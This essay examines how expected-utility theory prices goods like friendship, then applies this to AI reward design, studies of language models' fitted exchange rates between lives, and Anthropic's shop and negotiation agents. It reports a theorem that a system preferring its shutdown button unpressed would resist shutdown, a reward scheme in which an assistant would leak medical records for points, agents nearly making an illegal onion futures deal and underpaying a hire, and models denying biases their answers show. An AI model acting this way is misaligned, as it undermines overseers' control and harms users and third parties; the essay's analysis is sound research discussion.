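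Many people violate independence in a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. They prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. In both choices, the option with the $2,500 prize adds 1 percentage point to the risk of getting nothing, in return for a 33 percent chance of an extra $100. So the price these people put on that added risk depends on what else might happen.

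The continuity axiom matters most for pricing precious goods. It implies that a person would risk any loss, however terrible, if the chance of it were small enough. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but the encyclopedia points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

### From utility to an exchange rate

Let U(g, m) be a person's utility from an amount g of some good and an amount m of money. If both change slightly, utility changes by

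dU = (∂U/∂g) dg + (∂U/∂m) dm

A trade at the person's exchange rate leaves utility unchanged, so setting dU to zero gives the rate:

−dm/dg = (∂U/∂g) ÷ (∂U/∂m)

The exchange rate between a good and money is the good's marginal utility divided by that of a dollar. If another hour with friends this week would add 2 units of utility and another dollar would add 0.01, the rate is $200 an hour. For a richer person who would also gain 2 units from the hour but only 0.004 from the dollar, it is $500. The rate does not depend on the arbitrary unit used to measure utility, because doubling every utility would double both marginal utilities and leave their ratio unchanged.

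The formula covers small changes in goods that come in small amounts. To compensate someone for a whole friendship, one needs a sum s such that

U(no friendship, m + s) = U(friendship, m)

Exactly one sum of money would make up for the loss of a friend if more money always raises utility, raises it without sudden jumps, and can eventually bring it back to its level before the loss. The axioms of expected utility do not guarantee the last condition. The continuity axiom ensures that some *probability* of a loss will balance a gain, but not that any amount of money will balance a loss that is sure to happen.

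### Money can endanger a friendship it cannot buy

Suppose Lena has a close friend, Omar, and no savings. Her friendship with Omar gives her 150 units of utility, and m dollars give her 100(1 − e^(−m/10,000)) units. Her total utility is the sum of the two. Each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, and no amount of money gives her more than 100 units.

Lena's utility is 150 with Omar's friendship and no money. Without his friendship, it stays below 100 however rich she becomes, so no sum would compensate her for losing him. If the friendship had added only 80 to her utility, $16,094 would have compensated her exactly.

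Suppose somebody offers Lena $10,000 to do something that might end her friendship with Omar, and she keeps the money either way. The money gives her 63.2 units of utility. If the probability of losing the friendship is p, her expected loss is 150p, so she accepts if p is at most 63.2/150, or about 42 percent. The same calculation gives her limit for other sums.

| Payment | What it is worth to Lena | Highest risk she accepts |
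|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.1 | About 1 in 1,500 |
| $1,000 | 9.5 | 6.3% |
| $10,000 | 63.2 | 42.1% |
| Any sum, however large | Less than 100 | Less than 66.7% |

With the utility of money bounded, losing a friendship for certain no longer has a price, but a risk of losing it still does. An economist could calculate the value of a statistical friendship, as the EPA does for lives. Lena accepts a 1 in 1,500 risk for $10, which comes to $15,000 per expected friendship lost. Yet she would refuse $15,000 to give up Omar for certain, because the money is worth only 78 units of utility to her.

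A friend who would accept a 42 percent risk for $10,000 does not seem very devoted. Raising the value of the friendship to 15,000 would reduce the highest risk she would accept for that payment to 0.42 percent, but no finite value would reduce it to zero.

The ceiling on money also needs defending. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, points out that money has hardly any value apart from what it buys. If a million dollars would pay for an operation to save your mother's life, it is worth as much as her life. Philosophers who compare friendship with money usually have cars, cruises and fine meals in mind, and a ceiling of 100 may be reasonable for those. The ceiling therefore depends partly on what a society allows people to buy. If money could also buy safety, justice and public office, it would be worth more, and some friendships might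 acquire a price. Walzer wanted to block such purchases for other reasons, but blocking them would keep this ceiling low.

### Giving the friendship absolute priority

Someone who objects to accepting even a small risk to a friendship for money can give the friendship lexical priority. Lena would then compare any two options first by her chance of keeping Omar, and would consider money only if the chances were exactly equal. This violates the continuity axiom, because she would prefer a sure loss of $10 to any risk of losing Omar, however small.

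The problem is that very small risks decide everything. If answering a client's email before Omar's adds one in a billion to the chance that he drifts away, Lena must answer Omar first, even if she loses her job. Since almost everything she does affects that chance a little, money will hardly ever matter to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an absolute ban on killing innocent people has the same problem, because many acts carry some tiny chance of killing one.

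Lexical utility still has defenders. The philosophers Bartha and DesRoches proposed it in 2021 as a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should err on the side of caution when a catastrophe is possible. Stefánsson objected in 2024 that it gives too much weight to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as harms to public health do, and Bartha and DesRoches have since replied. According to the encyclopedia, the theory may also be useful in practice to people with little information or time to calculate, even if it is flawed in principle.

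Chang has an objection to lexical priority that does not involve risk. She imagines a slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher that consists of forced pleasantries. If friendship had lexical priority over market goods, this friendship would be better than a million dollars' worth of them. Chang thinks it is better than nothing, but she does not think it is better than that. She suggests instead calling a particular friendship "emphatically" better than a sum of money if it is better and would still be better however much money were added.

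Lena's original utility function already fits this description. Her friendship with Omar has a utility of 150, and no sum of money would make up for losing it. If her friendship with the butcher has a utility of 5, about $513 would make up for losing that one. So one can hold that some friendships have no price and still keep the continuity axiom, provided one accepts that it can be worth taking some risk of losing such a friendship in exchange for money.

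### Counting a sold friendship as a different outcome

Another way to avoid the conclusion that every good has a price is to keep all four axioms and change the list of outcomes. "Lena no longer sees Omar" may be too crude a description, because she might lose touch with him by moving away for a better job or by taking cash to stop seeing him, and she may care a great deal about the difference.

Suppose the friendship has a utility of 80 and having sold a friend has a utility of −100. If Lena moves away for the job, extra pay of $16,094 makes up for the loss. If a stranger offers cash for the friendship, the money would need a utility of 180, and no amount of money has that much. The same method can represent many moral rules, since an outcome's description can include that the person lied or broke a promise to reach it. It also works for purchases, since having a friend she hired would be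 a different outcome for Lena from having a friend who liked her.

If every apparent violation of the axioms can be excused by redescribing the options, the axioms rule nothing out. The person who pays to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, for example, could say that A after the three trades is a different thing from A before them. Some decision theorists respond by allowing a new description only where the difference is one that a person could reasonably care about. Others accept that the axioms rule nothing out and use the theory only to organise what they know about someone's beliefs and desires.

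The first response seems better for anyone who wants the axioms to guide choices, and it can easily distinguish losing a friend from selling one. But it requires a judgement, which the axioms cannot supply, about which distinctions between outcomes are reasonable. Anderson and Brennan would disagree about whether paid and unpaid surrogacy are different outcomes, though both could satisfy the axioms.

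### Raz on why friends refuse

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that friends do not rank friendship against money at all. Chang explains his argument with the case of an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. A friend would refuse and be indignant at the offer. Raz thinks that social conventions make these responses part of what friendship is. In his view, people who lack them may enjoy one another's company, but they are not friends. What matters is the direct exchange and what it symbolises, since the same person may move to another city for a higher salary and let a friendship lapse without anyone being indignant.

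Raz then argues that people refuse because they believe friendship and money are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Believing that the friendship is worth less than the money, or exactly as much, can't explain the refusal. He also rejects the belief that it is worth more, because someone who believed that should be glad to pay for a new friend, and people are not. This is constitutive incommensurability, in which believing the two are incomparable is part of being a friend, just as respecting the other person is. On this view, those who put money first make no mistake, but they are incapable of having friends.

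Chang answers that a person can surely think Eve worth more than a dollar and still be her friend. She also notes that incomparability is symmetric, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable does not express a high regard for either. She thinks people refuse to buy friends because it is impossible, and that a lonely yacht owner who could give God the yacht in return for a history of friendship with someone ought to make the trade.

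These replies are convincing about the belief, but they do not refute Raz's point about the refusal, which Chang grants for the sake of argument. Refusing a cash offer may well be part of being a friend, whatever the friend's philosophical view of value. Raz admitted that ranking the avoidance of a direct exchange first, friendship second and money third would explain the behaviour, but he denied that this ranking captured how people really value their friends.

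Chang's defence of comparison does not show that a single utility function is adequate either, since goods can be compared without a common unit. She has also argued that some goods are "on a par", which is different from being equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Raz's example of a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

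If such cases are genuine, completeness fails and no single function represents the person. Many philosophers use a set of functions instead. Lena might then have one function on which $20,000 would make up for leaving music and another on which it would take $80,000, with no fact about which is correct. An offer in between would be enough on one function but not on the other, so she has no exact exchange rate between music and money.

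This freedom could leave Lena worse off through choices that each seemed permissible. She could swap music for law, then swap law for a musical career slightly worse than her first. One reply is that a successful career requires commitment, which is a reason not to switch. That is plausible for careers, but less so for goods that people can exchange in an afternoon.

### Having a rate, selling and valuing

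Suppose Lena would find life without her friend Omar but with an inheritance of $16,094 exactly as good as her present life. She then has an exchange rate between friendship and money. She might still refuse to sell the friendship, because selling it would be her own act, and she may think it a betrayal. A person can also sell something without having an exchange rate for it. Someone in debt may pawn a grandmother's ring without being able to name a sum that would make up for its loss.

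An exchange rate between a friend and other goods does not show that a person values the friend in the wrong way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences meet certain conditions choose *as if* they were maximising a number, not that they have the number in mind. Lena may love Omar, while somebody else with the same preferences may value him only for his dinner invitations. Anderson's distinction between love and use depends on their reasons, which the utility function leaves out. Her objection has more force against someone who decides whether to keep a friend by consulting the function.

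### One reward for everything

Designers of AI systems often choose a numerical objective first and then train the system to increase it, so they cannot defend the objective as a mere description of choices the system would have made anyway. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. Most of them did not define values and used people's preferences as a substitute. In the standard method, people say which of two answers they prefer, a model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward for training the system.

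This method tends to build in completeness. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the people giving feedback usually cannot answer that two options are incomparable. If forced to choose, they may choose differently on another day, and the system will treat them as irrational.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which residents worked out six standards for pictures of public spaces, including safety, comfort and accessibility. The project collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and training reduced these to a single preferred image per pair by majority vote. Afterwards, people favoured the trained model's pictures more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were still neutral. A neutral answer may mean that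 two pictures are equally good, or that one is safer and the other more comfortable, and the training target does not record which.

The argument for a single utility function is that a system has to act. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) says that utility functions let systems weigh values against each other and find the best option, while rules need an exhaustive list of conditions. It adds that a utility function must also cover all the exceptions and combinations, so they still have to be listed.

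*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to rewards that add up several scores with fixed weights, because a high score for helpfulness can then cancel out a severe violation. Suppose an assistant earns up to 10 points for each task and loses 20 for leaking someone's medical records. It won't complete a single task if doing so is certain to leak them, but like Lena it will accept a risk, in this case up to 50 percent. If one leak would help it complete three tasks, it will leak the records, because the 30 points outweigh the penalty. Capping the reward for each task is therefore not enough to prevent leaks, since the rewards can still add up without limit.

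The same paper argues that fixed weights can never select some reasonable compromises. One plan might score 10 for helpfulness and 0 for privacy, another 0 and 10, and a third 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two plans gets 5 points or more, while the balanced plan gets 4. This is a good objection to adding weighted scores, but not to using one number. A function that multiplied the two scores would give the balanced plan 16 and the other two 0.

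### Constraints and floors

Many designers prefer to rule out certain acts before weighing anything. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that a system first discard the actions that violate constraints such as consent, legality or privacy, and then choose the best of the rest. In this design, the assistant can't trade the privacy of medical records for any number of completed tasks, just as a judge may not sell a verdict at any price.

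Benavoli and colleagues use lexical priority for an AI system that must obey an order to shut down. They build on Elliott Thornley's proof that a system which prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and that a system discerning enough to be useful will often have some preference about the button. If obeying the order adds 1,000 points, the system has a reason to disobey when a task is worth 1,001. They therefore make obedience infinitely more important than any task. They also make the system want to shut down only when someone tells it to.

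This is a better use of lexical priority than Lena's, because an order to shut down is usually clear. But when the order is unclear, the same problem arises. A system that gave obedience strict priority under uncertainty would have to stop working even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that a garbled message meant "shut down".

The usual remedy is a threshold, and *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* accepts that constraints may need one in practice. Suppose the assistant may take no action with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the records. It rejects a risk of 2 in 1,000 whatever the benefit, but it will take a risk of 0.9 in 1,000 to save a user two seconds, because risks below the threshold don't count against an action. A thousand such actions would probably leak something. The designer can limit the total risk or penalize small risks too, but a penalty that can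 be weighed against benefits puts a price on the risk.

Floors are a looser constraint, which protect a minimum of each good and allow trade-offs above it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, treats human flourishing this way, with several dimensions that cannot make up for one another at critical thresholds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws a similar idea from Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, who thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within limits, not maximising one of them. An assistant that plans someone's week might guarantee seven hours' sleep a night and four hours with friends, and accept paid work in the remaining time. Time with friends would then have a price in wages only beyond the fourth hour. Floors resemble Satz's minimum standards more than Raz's refusal to compare, since they protect a quantity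 of the good and allow the rest to be sold.

Floors do not settle what the assistant should do when a sick child means it cannot meet both floors. Even when it can, several plans may remain, none of them best in every respect. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping objectives separate only postpones the weighing until the system acts. The system must then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and people cannot answer every question. Spizzirri also argues that no correct weights exist, because values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

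Even if that stronger claim is true, some choices can still be compared. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* borrows Chang's example of justice and mercy. Even if the two values have no common measure, a state policy of proportionate punishment does more for political legitimacy than a traffic warden's decision to let one driver off. A system could handle many cases like this without a general exchange rate and leave the close ones to people. An observer who recorded enough of its decisions might still infer rates from them, much as Sunstein infers the value of a life from the safety rules an agency adopts. But if the rates differed between kinds of cases, no single utility function over those goods would fit all the decisions.

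## What language models do when asked to trade goods against each other

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted utility functions to their answers. From these they estimated how many American lives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up for one Japanese life, an exchange rate that OpenAI presumably did not intend.

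### From paired choices to an exchange rate

The researchers began with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. In each question, they described two outcomes, asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to answer "A" and others "B" regardless of the outcomes described.

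Since a model's answers can vary, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². They chose the values that made this formula match the observed choices as closely as possible:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. If both variances are 0.5 and x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. If the fitted utilities also predict comparisons left out of the fit, the preferences are fairly coherent.

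To get exchange rates, the researchers used outcomes that were quantities of a good, such as a number of people from one country saved from a terminal illness. They fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of a single unit, and a shows how fast utility rises with quantity. Two amounts exchange for each other when they have the same utility. Suppose a is 0.5 for both Japanese and American lives, and b is 1.15 higher for Japanese lives. Multiplying the number of Americans by ten adds 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15, to their utility, so ten American lives match one Japanese life. If a were 0.25 for both, the same gap in b would give an exchange rate of about 100 to 1. A rate can therefore be extreme because a model's answers depend heavily on nationality, or because they hardly depend on how many people are saved.

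The curve also rises without limit, unlike Lena's utility for money, so enough of any good will outweigh any given amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues left out goods whose utilities fitted the curve badly, but for the rest, the choice of curve guarantees an exchange rate.

### Coherent answers and disturbing rates

Larger models gave more coherent answers. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples violated transitivity. The utility larger models gave to a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

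GPT-4o's exchange rates got the most attention. They equated roughly ten American lives with one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives with one atheist life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

In October 2025 a blogger applied the method to newer models, in an article that Pirate Wires republished. In the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, saving a white person from a terminal illness was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's answers gave most racial groups almost equal value, but white people only a twentieth as much as the others. Only the answers from Grok 4 Fast, made by Elon Musk's xAI, valued people roughly equally across both race and sex.

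The results on immigration suggest that the models were responding partly to wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group on the list and "illegal aliens" less than any group except immigration officers, though the two phrases describe largely the same people. One could still describe the model as having a consistent utility function by counting the phrases as different outcomes, but the difference between them is hardly a reasonable basis for deciding whose life to save.

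### Good news or a choice between lives

The most damaging criticism came from someone who reran the published code. The original question did not say that the people in the rejected option would die, so a model could read it as asking which of two pieces of news was more welcome. People recover from illness every day, so a man might be happier to hear of an unexpected $30 refund than of a stranger's recovery, but he would not let the stranger die for $30. The critic therefore reworded the question to state who would live and who would die in each option. For example, in one option 600 Christians lived and 500 Muslims died, and in the other the Muslims lived and the Christians died.

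| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | About 12 | About 2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the countries stayed the same, but the gaps between them became much smaller. Money also lost value relative to lives. With the original wording, the smaller GPT-4o-mini chose $30 over saving a Muslim from a terminal illness 68 percent of the time when the money was listed second, and almost never when it was listed first. With the new wording, it chose to save the person more than 99.9 percent of the time, regardless of the order.

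Mantas Mazeika replied that GPT-4o-mini always chose the life when he tried the original question, and that nearly all the sums of money in that experiment had ranked below the lives. He also said that the researchers had meant to ask about news, so making the options mutually exclusive changed the states of the world being compared. That is a fair defence of the fitted utilities, but it undermines the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten Americans for one Japanese person, because a model can prefer one piece of news to another without being willing to sacrifice anybody. Mazeika agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

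A later project by the Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers work, has models compare people under four different wordings. In one, the model chooses which of two people it would work for, and in another, whose growing influence it would welcome. Using several wordings is an improvement because it can show which preferences depend on phrasing, but the project still switches off the models' extended reasoning.

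### Whether a model acts on its fitted utilities

A curve fitted to a model's answers gives an exchange rate for any pair of goods on it, including pairs the model was never asked to compare. The rate predicts how the model would answer a similar question, but finding out whether the model would act on that rate requires a separate experiment.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran an experiment on seven models. They first fitted utilities for policies and for saving the lives of people of different nationalities and religions and members of different species. The utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fit. Then they asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was selected as the best. The model had ranked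 some of these outcomes high and others low.

Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. These judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging a model to try hard produced the better piece 77 percent of the time, so the models doing the work had room to improve. They also did worse work when success would fund something harmful.

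This shows that the fitted utilities did not work as incentives, but they may still guide some decisions. A conscientious translator may work equally hard for two charities and still prefer one of them. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations.

### The price of an hour's wait

*Utility Engineering* asked models about states of the world, but people are more likely to want an assistant's help with small trades between money and comfort. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) told six models to decide for a user who relied on them completely. The user could receive between €0.10 and €1,000 for waiting longer for an appointment, walking to another one, going hungry until a late delivery arrived, or taking an electric shock. The models could answer only yes or no. The table gives the payment at which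 each model was as likely to accept as to refuse.

| Model | One hour's wait | 5 km walk | One hour's hunger | Shock at half the user's pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | Under €0.10 | Over €1,000 |
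| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

A user could sell an hour for 20 cents or for €11, depending on the assistant. Each price also depended on the wording. GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell to €2.49 when the user asked in the first person. Mixtral's rose to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor, which may be sensible. Llama's rose from €0.96 in English to over €1,000 in Chinese, a difference that a change of language can't justify. DeepSeek tended to refuse offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 for waiting, though it accepted similar sums.

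Mixtral refused every payment for pain to the user, however mild the shock. This resembles a person's refusal to end a friendship at any price, but it has at least four possible explanations. The model might put a ceiling on the value of money, give avoiding pain lexical priority over money, follow a rule against agreeing to hurt a user, or have a price above €1,000. Offering €1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of a shock would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model with a ceiling on the value of money should accept and one with lexical priority should refuse. Mixtral was not protecting the user's comfort in general, since it would leave the user hungry for an hour for less than 10 cents.

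### Consistency in newer models

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences like those in *Utility Engineering* extend to slightly different outcomes. They took 100 outcomes from that paper and wrote six variations of each, forming seven-step ladders from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a law that slightly slows the decline of a species to one that fully restores it. They had models compare every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers the fourth step to a statement should also prefer the fifth step to that statement.

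The models nearly always recognised the better step when they compared two steps directly. But across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 percent of the ladders kept their order when their steps were compared with an unrelated statement. GPT-5.4 scored 41 percent without reasoning and 59 percent with it, lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both times. This counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale, though companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which complicates the comparison. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered the score of GLM-4.5.

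The test is strict, since one changed answer in 20 can make a ladder fail, but it can also be too generous, since a ladder passes if the answers don't change from step to step. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80 percent, but its average answers hardly changed between steps. Most models chose the ladder's statement more often at higher steps, even where their answers didn't follow the exact order of the steps.

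Averaging across presentation orders can make a model's ranking look more consistent than it is. Suppose a model chooses A over B 95 percent of the time when A comes first, and 40 percent of the time when B does. The average is 67.5 percent, which looks like a moderate preference for A, though the model's usual choice changed with the order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models, without reasoning, which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of examples in two orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. After averaging, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible hierarchy, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, but none of the individual sets had produced the averaged rankings.

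A model might instead switch between several rankings, much like a person whom philosophers represent with a set of utility functions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports this for openly available models. But a mixture of consistent rankings fitted only 13 of the 60 sets of answers that Wasson and colleagues collected, so switching does not explain most of the disorder they found.

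### When a model may decline to choose

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot say that two goods are equal or incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes chose the same letter even when the options were swapped. They interpreted this as indifference, and found that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This is good evidence that these answers do not express a strong preference. But a model might also repeat a letter because it could not compare the options, and averaging would then score the two as exactly equal.

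When other researchers gave GPT-4o the option of a neutral answer, it consistently valued human lives equally regardless of nationality. Its forced answers may still reveal a slight bias that breaks ties, but that is very different from a willingness to let ten people die for one.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time, but the comparisons they still decided were informative. When Llama 3.1 405B had these options, the correlation between its ranking of values and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so often enough that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

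An answer of "depends" doesn't necessarily mean two values are incomparable. Anyone might give it when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, because that depends on which lie and which secret are involved. A better test, following Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, would slightly improve one of two outcomes and check whether the model stays neutral between them.

Models can also be more decisive than people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked several older models which of two patients should get a kidney, and allowed them to flip a coin. People often took that option, but models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. In another test, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits.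 This could reflect lexical priority or just a very heavy weight on age. The test can't distinguish the two because it compared only a 30-year-old with a 70-year-old.

After the researchers trained some models on human decisions, the models started to flip coins, but mostly in cases where the person had made a choice. A model's neutral answer may therefore be a habit learned in training, and is weak evidence about whether the model can compare the goods.

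### One scale, or a method that imposes one

The experiments support both explanations. Forcing a choice does not by itself make answers predictable, so the 94 percent accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman found must reflect some order in the models' preferences, at least for one wording. But the method also shapes the results, because it requires an answer to every comparison, averages away reversals, and fits a curve that gives any two goods an exchange rate. The exact rates are much less reliable than the rankings, since GPT-4o's rates changed so much with the wording.

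Rates taken from a single fitted function cannot show that a model has a common scale, because the function makes them agree with each other. Measuring each rate separately would give better evidence. GPT-4o's price was €5.32 for an hour's wait and €22.25 for a 5 km walk, so if it weighs both discomforts on one scale, it should choose the wait for a user over the walk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices rank the two the other way, so it should choose the walk. Cedro and colleagues compared each discomfort only with money, so they did not test either prediction.

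## AI agents that buy and negotiate, and the sales society forbids

The models in these experiments named prices for trades that never took place, but in 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models run a real shop. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent called Claudius found suppliers and set prices for vending machines in the company's offices, while another agent, Seymour Cash, acted as the shop's chief executive. Both were purchasing agents, AI systems that search, negotiate or pay on behalf of a person or firm.

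### A contract for onions

An Anthropic engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour Cash proposed $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between $0.65 and the market price. If onions then cost $0.80 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer $60. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would pay the shop $60.

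Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans trading in such contracts for onions. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised.

They could not have told from the deal itself that it was forbidden. Both sides wanted it, a loss of $60 would have ruined nobody, and the engineer would have gained some protection against rising prices. Congress passed the Act after traders cornered the Chicago onion market in the 1950s, which nobody could do with 400 pounds. The Act does not mention potatoes. An agent that checks only whether a deal is profitable and harmless will therefore miss the rule, as will a person who has never heard of it.

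The agents did not examine the objection either, and Seymour Cash accepted it as readily as the proposal. The Act covers contracts made on or under the rules of a "board of trade", so a lawyer might doubt that it applies to a bet in an office lunchroom. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

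Claudius also came close to breaking employment law. When an employee reported thefts from the shop's fridge, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Unlike the ban on onion futures, a minimum wage has a familiar moral purpose, which is to prevent the desperate exchanges on Walzer's list. That purpose hardly applied to this employee, who already had a job at Anthropic, but the law makes no exception for workers who are comfortably off. The purpose also does not determine the figure, so an agent that could fully explain why minimum wages exist would still have to look up the amount.

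Adding a second agent did not prevent these mistakes, probably because Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic had more success when it made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. A similar procedure could require an agent to look up the law before agreeing to a new kind of contract.

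### What OpenAI will not list

OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated on 29 September 2026, lists the exchanges the company blocks, meaning what merchants may not offer through its shopping services. OpenAI groups the entries mainly by type of product and seldom gives a reason, so the table sorts some of them by the reason that seems most likely.

| Likely reason | What merchants may not list |
|---|---|
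| Harm | Explosives, poisons, recalled products, spyware, lists of people's personal data |
| Vulnerability | Gambling, supplements for weight loss |
| Corruption | Human blood, breast milk and body parts; social media followers and likes |
| Law | Counterfeits, prescription medicines, pepper spray, live animals |
| Payment risk | Charter flights, timeshares, cruise tickets, debt relief |

Several entries could go in more than one row. OpenAI may prohibit the sale of blood and breast milk because they can carry infections, but a rule aimed only at infection could exempt milk banks that test and pasteurise their milk, and OpenAI's does not. OpenAI may think that such things should not be for sale, or it may have no way to inspect them. The policy also puts live animals under wildlife contraband. People can lawfully buy a puppy in most places, so the law does not fully explain that entry, though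 concern for the animals might.

Gambling is legal in many countries, and the usual objection is that some customers cannot stop. Lists of personal data differ because the people most at risk are those listed, who take no part in the sale. Bought followers resemble the honours on Walzer's list of blocked exchanges, because paying for 10,000 followers does not win a singer the regard of 10,000 people.

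OpenAI says it bans charter flights because such travel services carry a high risk of chargebacks, in which a customer gets the bank to reverse a payment. That gives customers no moral reason to avoid booking one elsewhere. Debt relief is also banned because payment networks often restrict it, although its customers are often desperate enough that Satz would worry about it too. A refusal is therefore little evidence of anyone's moral views unless the company gives its reason.

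Few of Walzer's fourteen blocked exchanges appear in the policy. It does not mention votes or public offices, presumably because merchants do not list them and must obey the law anyway. But it does exclude wine, which most adults can buy at a supermarket. For now, people can still buy the excluded goods elsewhere. If most people shopped through two or three assistants, a company's refusal to list something would work much more like a legal ban, even though no legislature had voted for it.

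### Agents on both sides of a bargain

In December 2025 Anthropic let AI agents negotiate with one another over its employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a budget of $100, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard identical to one its recipient already owned.

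Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everyone in this market. Anthropic also ran three simulated markets with the same people and goods, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Anthropic estimated that, for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

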